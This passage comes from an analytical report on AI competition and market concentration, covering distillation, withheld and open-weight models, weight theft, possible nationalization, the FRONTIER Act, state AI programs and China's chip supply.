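But the leader gets the third generation first, and can already be using it to build the fourth while the follower waits for access. The follower can save a great deal of money, but to get ahead it would have to make better use of the same model as a researcher, with better ideas, more chips or a better base model. The argument therefore counts against the claim that early spending buys a permanent lead, but it doesn't show that the follower will win.

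Catching up through distillation assumes that the leader sells its best model. A leader could keep that model for internal use and sell a weaker one, or sell only products the model has made, such as software or drug designs. It could also sell narrow systems that are excellent at law or accounting but of little use for AI research. And if automated research takes a lot of compute, the leader could limit how much any customer can use.

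A leader that withholds a model gives up revenue that could have paid for chips. If rivals have models almost as good, the leader would also lose customers to them while doing little to slow anyone down. So leaders are most likely to withhold models when they are well ahead, or when the models are worth more for research than customers would pay for them. Automated research makes both conditions more likely.

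### Anthropic's restriction on Fable

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards to stop people from using the model for frontier AI development. But Anthropic's own researchers used Fable for this work, along with Mythos, a more powerful model unavailable to the public. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic said it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode America's advantage.

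Much of the anger was about Anthropic hiding the safeguards from users, which it had done to make them harder to get around. Someone working on a competing system could have received worse answers without knowing that the safeguards were the cause. After widespread criticism, Anthropic quickly agreed to disclose the safeguards, but it kept them in place.

Andy Konwinski, the founder of the Laude Institute, objected to the secrecy and also argues, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, that Anthropic was wrong to assume the decision was its to make. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to support a shared research centre with frontier-scale compute, so that scientists can work on advanced AI without joining a private developer. Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, describes a meeting that Konwinski's institute organized at the end of June, where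 researchers worried that talent, data and compute were collecting inside a few companies. Konwinski accepts that the shared centre wouldn't match the largest developers' budgets, so it would add a source of ideas rather than another frontier developer.

Transformer points out that a company might restrict access in the same way whether it is trying to protect the public or entrench itself. Some people suggest that Anthropic also had an unstated motive, which is that a larger lead might make it easier to pause for safety. Whatever the motive, a follower can't use the model to do research.

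The restriction probably won't stop all AI research. Much of that research is ordinary programming and data analysis, which Anthropic can't block entirely without losing the customers who bring in most of its revenue. Withholding a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is more reliable.

### What a two-month delay does to followers

Even a short delay before release matters once progress is fast. Suppose a leader finishes a model, keeps it private for two months, and improves at four times the old pace during that time. By release day, the leader has moved beyond that model by what would once have taken 2 × 4 = 8 months. A follower that depends on the leader's models is therefore at least that far behind, even if it can copy the released model instantly.

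Copying takes time too. The capability gap is

gap = pace × (months held back + months needed to copy)

| Months held back | Months needed to copy | Gap at the old pace | Gap at four times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 28 |

Followers can start distilling a new model quickly. In February, Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But after collecting answers, the follower still has to train and test the student model.

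Eight months of progress at the old pace is about nine points on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 in August. So a two-month delay wouldn't give the leader overwhelming power over everybody else, but holding a model back for six months while the pace kept rising might. The calculation assumes that followers make no progress beyond what they copy. Followers with strong research of their own could be closer, so withholding a model is more effective against imitators than against a rival like Google.

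### What open weights provide

Some developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. The original developer can't later withdraw the model, watch how people use it or enforce a ban on using it for AI research. If an open model could do research, a lagging developer could run as many copies of it as its chips allowed.

Open weights also make distillation more efficient. The follower can see the teacher's full probabilities for each token and train the student to match them, instead of training it only on the teacher's text. The follower can also have the student write its own answers and the teacher score every token, a method called on-policy distillation. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model. On-policy distillation raised the model's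 AIME score from 55 to 74.4 percent using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning used nearly ten times as many and reached only 67.6 percent.

Moonshot used the same method on its own models. It trained nine specialists by reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one model, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of technical notes on the model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that other developers can study the result, adapt it or use it as a teacher.

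Chips are the most obvious thing that open weights don't provide. K3's published files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), so just loading one copy would fill the memory of at least twenty Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of launch because it was running out of computing capacity.

Even with models as good as the leader's, a follower could make much slower research progress because it has fewer chips. Suppose the two have identical AI researchers, but the follower has a tenth as many chips. It can run a tenth as many researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so under the formula for software progress that Tadepalli quotes, it makes a tenth of the progress. The real gap in compute may be close to that. OpenAI planned to run its automated research intern on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in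 total, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

Published weights also don't include the developer's training data, the practice problems it built for reinforcement learning or the results of its failed experiments. A follower can improve an open model without these, but it would need most of them to train a successor from scratch. And it gets the next model only if the developer publishes that too.

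### How far behind open models are

The best open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by months. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about three months since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to eight months in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Kimi K3's lag behind the record grew from about five months in August 2026 to almost nine by late November.

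These figures could be too favorable to open models. Zvi thinks K3 did better on benchmarks than it does in practice, and distillation may contribute to such gaps, since a student model learns most about the tasks in its training prompts. The comparison also leaves out whatever the closed developers haven't released.

Developers can benefit from methods that reach an old level of ability with less compute, even if they don't use open models. Aaron Scher argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the usual estimate, in which the compute needed halves every eight months, could greatly understate how fast that requirement falls for followers. Estimates like his are based on how much compute later models needed to match an earlier frontier, so they include any gains from training on other models' outputs.

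| Rate at which the compute needed falls | Share of the original compute after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 8 months | 59 percent | 35 percent |
| Sixtyfold a year | 13 percent | 1.7 percent |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's frontier in a little under seven months at the faster rate, but would need more than two years at the slower one. Both rates come from a period when people published many of their methods and leading models were commercially available. If leaders kept their methods secret and their best models private, the faster rate would probably fall more than the slower one, because it depends more on copying.

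A follower with modest hardware may also save less from a new method than the leader does. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the efficiency gains of the past decade came from methods that help more as models get larger.

### Whether developers would still publish their best models

A developer that is short of chips has good reasons to publish its model's weights. Chan explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let a company like Moonshot spread its influence even when it can't serve every user itself. It can still earn money from subscriptions and from selling access to the copies it runs itself.

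Those reasons weaken once a model can do most AI research. A company that publishes such a model gives every rival the same research ability, and rivals with more chips can run more copies of it. A leader with a better model would gain little, but competitors just behind the publisher could catch up with it at once. A company far behind might still publish, to win users or to reduce what the leader can charge. Ball complained that open models cut the commercial return on frontier research.

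Governments may not let companies decide whether to release open weights. Ball argues that, without a major breakthrough in safety, the national security risks of open frontier models are becoming too severe to accept. A model that can find weaknesses in computer systems or help design a pathogen is available to everyone once its weights are public, and users can train away its safeguards.

Others see the danger in having too few models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that relying on one model would create a single point of failure and make the world more vulnerable. In July, he shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Nvidia would also profit from open models, since free models encourage people to buy chips. David Sacks,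 an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

One country can't end open release by itself. An American ban wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and China might prefer open models to an American monopoly on AI research. A ban also couldn't recall files that people had already downloaded. Still, the more useful a model is for weapons and for building its own successor, the less likely either government is to let a company give it away. The strongest models will probably stay closed for longer after transformative AI than they do now, though this guess about politics could easily be wrong. Followers could still use older open models, which would keep them from falling below those models' level.

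### Theft of weights

Someone could also steal the leader's weights and have an exact copy of the model. Withholding a model from customers would not prevent this. Weights are also small enough to steal. K3's, for example, would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive.

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways of attacking a developer and concluded that companies couldn't yet withstand a determined attack by the most capable states. A theft of weights just before superintelligence could therefore close most of a gap overnight, at least for a state with enough chips to use them.

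The thief would get only one model, though, not the means to produce the next. If the leader kept improving at four times the old pace, after six months the stolen copy would be behind by two years of progress at the old pace. To stay close, the thief would have to improve the model as fast as the leader did or keep stealing new ones.

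## Nationalization and government-ordered mergers

A state can buy shares in a developer on its own territory, decide when the developer may release its models, or take the company over, so it doesn't need to steal the weights. Some of these measures could cut the number of frontier developers in the country to one, while others would leave it unchanged.

### Forms of state control

The effect of nationalization or a government-ordered merger on the number of frontier developers depends on whether the developers involved keep training their own frontier models. The table assumes a country that starts with four developers.

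| Form of control | What the developer loses | Independent projects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | Part of its profits, perhaps some votes | 4 |
| Control over releases | The choice of when to sell a model, and to whom | 4 |
| Priority claim on compute | Some of its chips | 4 if the claim is small, 1 if a single project gets all the new chips |
| Public–private consortium | Its own frontier training runs, in the end | 4 at first, 1 once every member stops training separately |
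| Forced merger of two developers | Its independence | 3 |
| State ownership | Control of the company | 4 if the state keeps the teams apart, 1 if it combines them |

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that governments usually begin nationalization with shares, subsidies, public contracts and control over chips rather than seizure. By that standard, he thinks the nationalization of AI has already begun. The United States has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and India may take one in Sarvam AI, a developer it supports with public computing power. Neither stake reduces the number of developers, and a stake might even preserve one, because a government that owns part of a failing company has a reason to rescue it. Kalash wants the terms of any public stake to rule out automatic rescues.

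Governments can also bring about mergers without ordering them. In 1993, Pentagon officials warned the heads of American arms manufacturers that a shrinking defence budget couldn't support them all. The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence then fell from 51 to five. The warning worked because the Pentagon was the main customer. AI developers earn most of their revenue from other customers, so they could more easily ignore a similar warning.

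A government can own several competing projects. The US government owned the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and set up Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. A government that owned several AI developers could likewise keep their teams separate, but would have little reason to if it had taken them over to pool scarce chips.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

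He argues that no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up if it could decide a war. He also thinks that companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies without help from intelligence agencies, and that decisions about using such a system need a chain of command that answers to the public, which companies lack. He expected officials to pay little attention until AI alarmed them and then to move quickly, as they did when Covid spread in early 2020.

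Aschenbrenner expected developers to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, without a military takeover. They might become defence contractors or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and their core researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could survive as businesses, but there would be only one frontier project.

For this forecast to come true, officials must believe that superintelligence is close and that companies can't protect it from spies, and they must act before anyone builds it. There are signs that the first two conditions are developing. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it is entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October OpenAI discovered an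 alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. But officials have so far responded by supervising the companies, and the dates Aschenbrenner gave have not yet arrived.

### A partnership that absorbs private developers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more gradual route to a single Western project. The United States, allied democracies and the main AI and chip companies would share the cost of building computing clusters and training frontier models on them. The US government would make most of the decisions. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter program, in which the United States and its allies shared the cost of the F-35 and Lockheed Martin was the lead contractor.

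The partners would first agree on funding and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since companies would already have bought the current one. They would then train one frontier model as a pilot. If it went well, they would build a larger cluster for the next generation, and decide every one to two years whether to continue.

The partnership would absorb the private developers only after that. Belfield would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it, rather than ban private training runs. Other companies could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. They could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's, but they would struggle to stay at the frontier with older hardware. Belfield describes this as a move "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". China would remain outside,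 although the partnership might later negotiate arms-control agreements with it.

The plan depends on compute continuing to drive progress. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge clusters. Allies would also have to commit money early, and companies would have to join willingly, which probably means letting them profit. Belfield ranks the allied project above a private or purely American one on legitimacy, safety and avoiding conflict, but last on feasibility.

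Part of Belfield's case is that clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars could be too expensive for private companies. But the largest technology companies are already spending on that scale, so governments don't yet need to step in for lack of private money, though a long fall in AI shares could change that.

Time is the more serious problem. The partnership would need one to two years for a pilot and another one to two for a larger training run, plus time for the initial negotiations, before it absorbed anyone. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano's estimate of about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If it does come that soon, a partnership that started now would still be planning its pilot, so a government in a hurry would have to begin with the merger.

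### What the US government had done by late 2026

In spring 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The request was therefore partly an informal way to reserve compute for the government.

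No law gave the White House this power, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. But its relations with the government were already poor, and the administration had designated it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In *AI #167*, Zvi thought the veto was probably illegal but doubted that this would stop the White House.

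Trump then cancelled the signing of an executive order on testing models before release because he thought the order was too burdensome. Days later he signed it with one change, according to Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

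*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. That same summer, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks.

These measures didn't reduce the number of developers, but they could affect the gap between them. Nineteen days is about two-fifths of the seven weeks that a model typically holds the top score. A 30-day review also delays followers that rely on copying, just as a leader's choice to hold a model back would.

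OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, so that citizens would share in its profits. This would leave OpenAI independent of its rivals. Kalash points out that the stake could be cheap political insurance for the company, because a government that owns shares may be less willing to investigate it or break it up.

In late September, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors and is unenforceable in court. Hashim and Irwin report that the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, held its first meeting in October. The force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting incidents. Both initiatives supervise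 separate companies without combining them. A draft White House memo from the spring even told agencies to use several AI providers, which would help keep more than one in business.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a more formal system, the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from Rep. Obernolte's office. The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements increase with a developer's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous three years.

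| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50m and spending of at least $1bn | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5bn and spending of at least $10bn | Hire a government-licensed organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

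Because the heaviest requirements apply only to the richest companies, they probably wouldn't drive many smaller developers out of the market.

The emergency powers could have a larger effect. The commerce secretary could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as materially contributing to an attack that killed 50 people. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the risk remained. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court.

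Suppose a 90-day order stopped a developer's research entirely while its rivals worked at four times the old pace. The developer would fall behind by 12 months of progress at the old pace, enough to move it from the lead to the edge of a 12-month limit on the capability gap. In practice it would lose less, because an order applies to a particular model and the developer could continue working on its others. Still, a series of orders against one company could remove it from the frontier without anyone seizing it.

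Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, outlined a revised version in November. According to Hashim and colleagues, it adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It also treats federal rules as a minimum and would override only weaker state laws, whereas the July version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

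The change could matter most in California, where several leading developers are based. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. A cap that applied equally to every developer in California would slow them all without reducing their number, so Chinese developers might get closer to them.

Neither version of the FRONTIER Act has passed. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and 259 in the House. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but that an override would be very hard.

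### Legal powers in the United States and China

The US government would most likely rely on the Defense Production Act for a large project. According to Belfield, the Act mainly lets the government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. The government could use it to get chips for a public project first, which could leave private developers short of them. The Act also gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, so it could help a consortium.

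The Defense Production Act doesn't provide a clear way to take over a company. The original 1950 law allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.3tn when it floated in November, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending.

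Informal pressure faces fewer limits, and the government can use it to change who runs a company it doesn't own. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it didn't intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive after a scandal. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, and the board reinstated him within a week.

China has more direct means. The Communist Party has committees inside many private companies, and the state sometimes buys a small stake that gives it unusual influence. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. Many chatbots have to pass a security assessment before developers can offer them to the public. In 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. In 2015, China merged its two state-owned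 train manufacturers to create a stronger exporter.

Chinese leaders could therefore combine the country's AI developers more easily than an American president could, but so far they haven't. In August, five Chinese developers were within about twelve months of the frontier, so even a state with strong powers over its companies may prefer to let them compete.

### Obstacles to a takeover

The legal limits mainly protect companies from seizure. A developer that sued over a lesser demand could win, but it could also lose contracts or export permission during the months in court. De Mooy thinks developers have probably complied with the government because resisting would harm them more. The courts would also be less of an obstacle if an AI disaster persuaded Congress to authorize a takeover.

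A more practical problem is that a government project could lose staff. Ball says in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers, and doubts that a government project could employ them. Belfield expects many others to object to security clearances, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Some of those who left could strengthen competitors abroad.

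The formula for software progress that Tadepalli quotes gives a rough idea of the cost. If a developer lost half its research labor and kept its chips, progress would slow by about a third. But if a government combined four equal developers and half of all their researchers left, the merged project would have twice the labor and four times the compute that each had before. It would progress about 2.7 times as fast as any one of them had alone:

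2^0.55 × 4^0.45 ≈ 2.7

This assumes the merged teams don't get in each other's way. A single project might also try fewer ideas than four rivals would. Losing staff matters less once AI systems do most of the research, so transformative AI could make a takeover easier, provided the government could still get the chips and models.

Bureaucratic delays could use up the advantage. The FRONTIER Act gives the new regulator 180 days to write its most important rules, yet it provides no clear funding or hiring authority, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Even a short delay would matter once research had sped up. A government that took over several developers would have to settle their contracts, combine their computer systems and decide who was in charge while a foreign rival kept working.

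Companies will also try to shape the rules. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in Lehane's (2026) *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, with much weaker rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers than the FRONTIER Act, according to a comment by Charlie Bullock in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock acknowledges that a president could abuse such powers against a company he disliked, so Anthropic's caution may not be purely self-interested.

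The AI industry's political spending has bought it less influence than it hoped. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100m from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin report that it raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026, and that Brockman withdrew a $25m donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Companies can probably weaken a bill more easily than they can stop a government that has decided superintelligence is a matter of national survival.

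### Whether other countries would respond

A takeover in one country could lead others to start projects of their own. After the Second World War, the United States cut Britain off from the nuclear research that British scientists had contributed to. Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

American allies would have some leverage over a US-only AI project, which Belfield notes would still need chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan. If Washington excluded its allies, they could withhold these and build their own project, using British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield considers this a second-best option for the allies, and he doubts that Asian countries that depend on American protection would risk it. The threat might be more useful as a way to get into the American project than as a plan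 to build another one.

Belfield expects a rival state to see a purely American national project as a threat, and to respond by racing, negotiating or threatening force. If China chose to race, it could pool the chips of its existing developers in one project, so an American merger might also reduce the number of Chinese developers. If the United States combined four developers, China combined five and the excluded allies started one, the total would fall from nine to three.

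The allied project would also take years to build its clusters, just as Britain took six years to test an atomic bomb after losing American help. If superintelligence arrived before the clusters were ready, only the American and Chinese projects would be near the frontier. Bringing allies into the American project would remove much of their reason to build another, but China would have as much reason as before to continue its own.

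## State programs that create new competitors

A government can also try to create a frontier developer where none exists. Kalash argues that no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI, and many governments have started programs to avoid this. A program adds a competitor only if it gets close to the frontier and stays there.

### What a state has to assemble

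A frontier developer needs AI chips, electricity, researchers, training data and enough money to keep paying for them for years. Chips are the most obvious expense. Epoch AI assumes a price of roughly $40,000 for one of Nvidia's B300 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $4bn, excluding the data centre.

Electricity can take longer to arrange. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build.

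Good researchers are scarce, but they cost much less than the chips they use. Most training text comes from the web, so any state can collect it. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are harder to produce, which is one reason trailing developers distill the leaders' models.

A state also has to keep increasing its spending. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continues and a state takes three years to install a fixed order of chips, the industry will by then be buying about 16 times as much computing power each quarter as when the state placed its order.

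### Programs outside the United States and China

The table gives figures that governments announced, mostly in 2025. The last column uses Epoch AI's scores from August 2026, when every developer within twelve months of the leader was American or Chinese.

| Program | Public money | Chips | Lag of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20bn planned for up to five AI gigafactories | About 100,000 planned for each, and about 24,000 already in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | About 19 months (Mistral) |
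| India | About $1.2bn over five years | About 38,000 available at subsidized prices | Over 12 months |
| South Korea | 10.1tn won (about $7bn) for AI in the 2026 budget | About 13,000 bought in 2025 and 50,000 planned | Over 12 months |
| Japan | More than ¥10tn (about $65bn) for AI and chip manufacturing by 2030 | About 6,000 in the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | Over 12 months |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Sovereign wealth funds, with no single official total | American licences for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips each | Over 12 months |
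| United Kingdom | £2bn for its AI action plan | About 5,400 in the Isambard-AI supercomputer | Over 12 months |

The European and South Korean programs come closest to aiming at the frontier. The EU wants its gigafactories, which are computing centres, to be used to train very large models, but they still need a developer to use them, and Mistral is the obvious candidate. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to train models from scratch and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages until two remained. Its target was 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, so meeting it would still leave the country slightly behind.

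The other programs mostly adapt existing models or serve local needs. Sarvam built one of its 2025 models on a Mistral model, and the Emirati model K2 Think started from Alibaba's Qwen. Much of Japan's funding is for chip factories. Britain's supercomputers mainly serve scientists and start-ups, and the country's best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Such programs can give a country better AI in its own languages, or somewhere to process sensitive data, without adding a frontier competitor.

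Even the European plan's €20bn is only about 3 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend this year.

The Gulf states have money and energy, but they need American permission to buy the best chips. In 2024, the US government made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, according to The Decoder. In return, G42 kept its access to Nvidia chips. It also secured a $1.5bn investment from Microsoft. A Gulf developer that reached the frontier would therefore probably belong to the American bloc.

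### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

China is the only other country with developers near the frontier, although the state has paid for little of their work directly. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50bn yuan ($7.4bn), including 1bn yuan from the national AI investment fund and 10bn yuan from Tencent, according to a Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026).

The most detailed account of what holds Chinese developers back comes from notes of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, which leaked on 23 July 2026. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the notes when Zhang reported on them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. But according to people who spoke to Fan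 and Li for *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026), DeepSeek suspended its next funding round within days of the leak, which suggests that the notes were at least partly genuine.

Liang said that DeepSeek needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. He blamed a lack of computing power for all of China's disadvantages in AI, including those in talent and applications.

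Liang's figure of 200,000 chips is plausible. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950s could finish a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Liang said that the largest models use about 800 billion. With the same amount of training text, a model that large would need nearly eight times the computation. That would take 200,000 chips about three months and 16,000 chips more than three years. The final run may also be a fifth or less of the computing that a new model requires, because researchers have to test their ideas first.

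Liang counted four Huawei chips as equal to one from Nvidia. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for answering users' questions, but thinks training takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one Nvidia GB300. On that estimate, the 200,000 chips Liang wanted would equal 20,000 to 25,000 of Nvidia's for training, less than two days of Nvidia's production this year.

Chinese developers can train large models on domestic chips, though with difficulty. Meituan, a delivery company, reported training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham considers the claim technically feasible but notes that outsiders can't verify it, and LongCat performs well below the leading models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia when Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a run.

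According to the leaked notes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and has about a twentieth of their computing power. If the compute needed to match an older model halves every eight months, a developer with a twentieth of the compute should be about 35 months behind. If it instead falls sixtyfold a year, as Scher proposed for followers, the lag would be about nine months. DeepSeek's own estimate is between the two, so it has made up for much of its chip shortage through better methods, distillation or both.

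### How many chips China can make

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million this year, twice the total capacity that Transformer gave. The lower figure appears to cover only the Ascend 950PR, a model with slower memory. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, which are also much more powerful. In the table, Epoch AI converts both companies' output into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

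| Year and source of Huawei's memory | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 0.88 million | 23 million | Under 4 percent |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1 percent |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese expansion | 12 to 18 million | Nearly 100 million, if output stops growing in 2028 | 12 to 18 percent |

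The assumption in the last row favors Huawei. If Nvidia's output instead grew 2.5-fold a year after 2028, Huawei's share in 2030 would be only 2 or 3 percent.

The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. China's main memory manufacturer, CXMT, is expanding quickly, so by 2028 each chip's low performance will limit Huawei almost as much as the memory shortage.

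Making each chip better is harder. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. China can't buy these machines, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will produce their own before 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead, but its first AI chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

Other Chinese firms also supply AI chips, including Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025. But chips from different manufacturers use different software and networks, so developers can't easily combine them for one training run.

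### Smuggled and rented chips

China has far more computing power than its own factories have provided. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two researchers estimated the total separately. One counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other added up the computing work that Chinese companies need to run and got about 2.8 million, with a lot of guesswork.

Smuggling accounts for much of this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Liang reportedly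 told investors that larger internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2bn for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres. American law allowed such rentals as of May, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict them, according to Asia Times.

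Chinese developers are close to the frontier partly because American restrictions have gaps. If the US government closed those gaps shortly before transformative AI arrived, several of these developers could fall more than twelve months behind the frontier.

### Export controls before and after 2030

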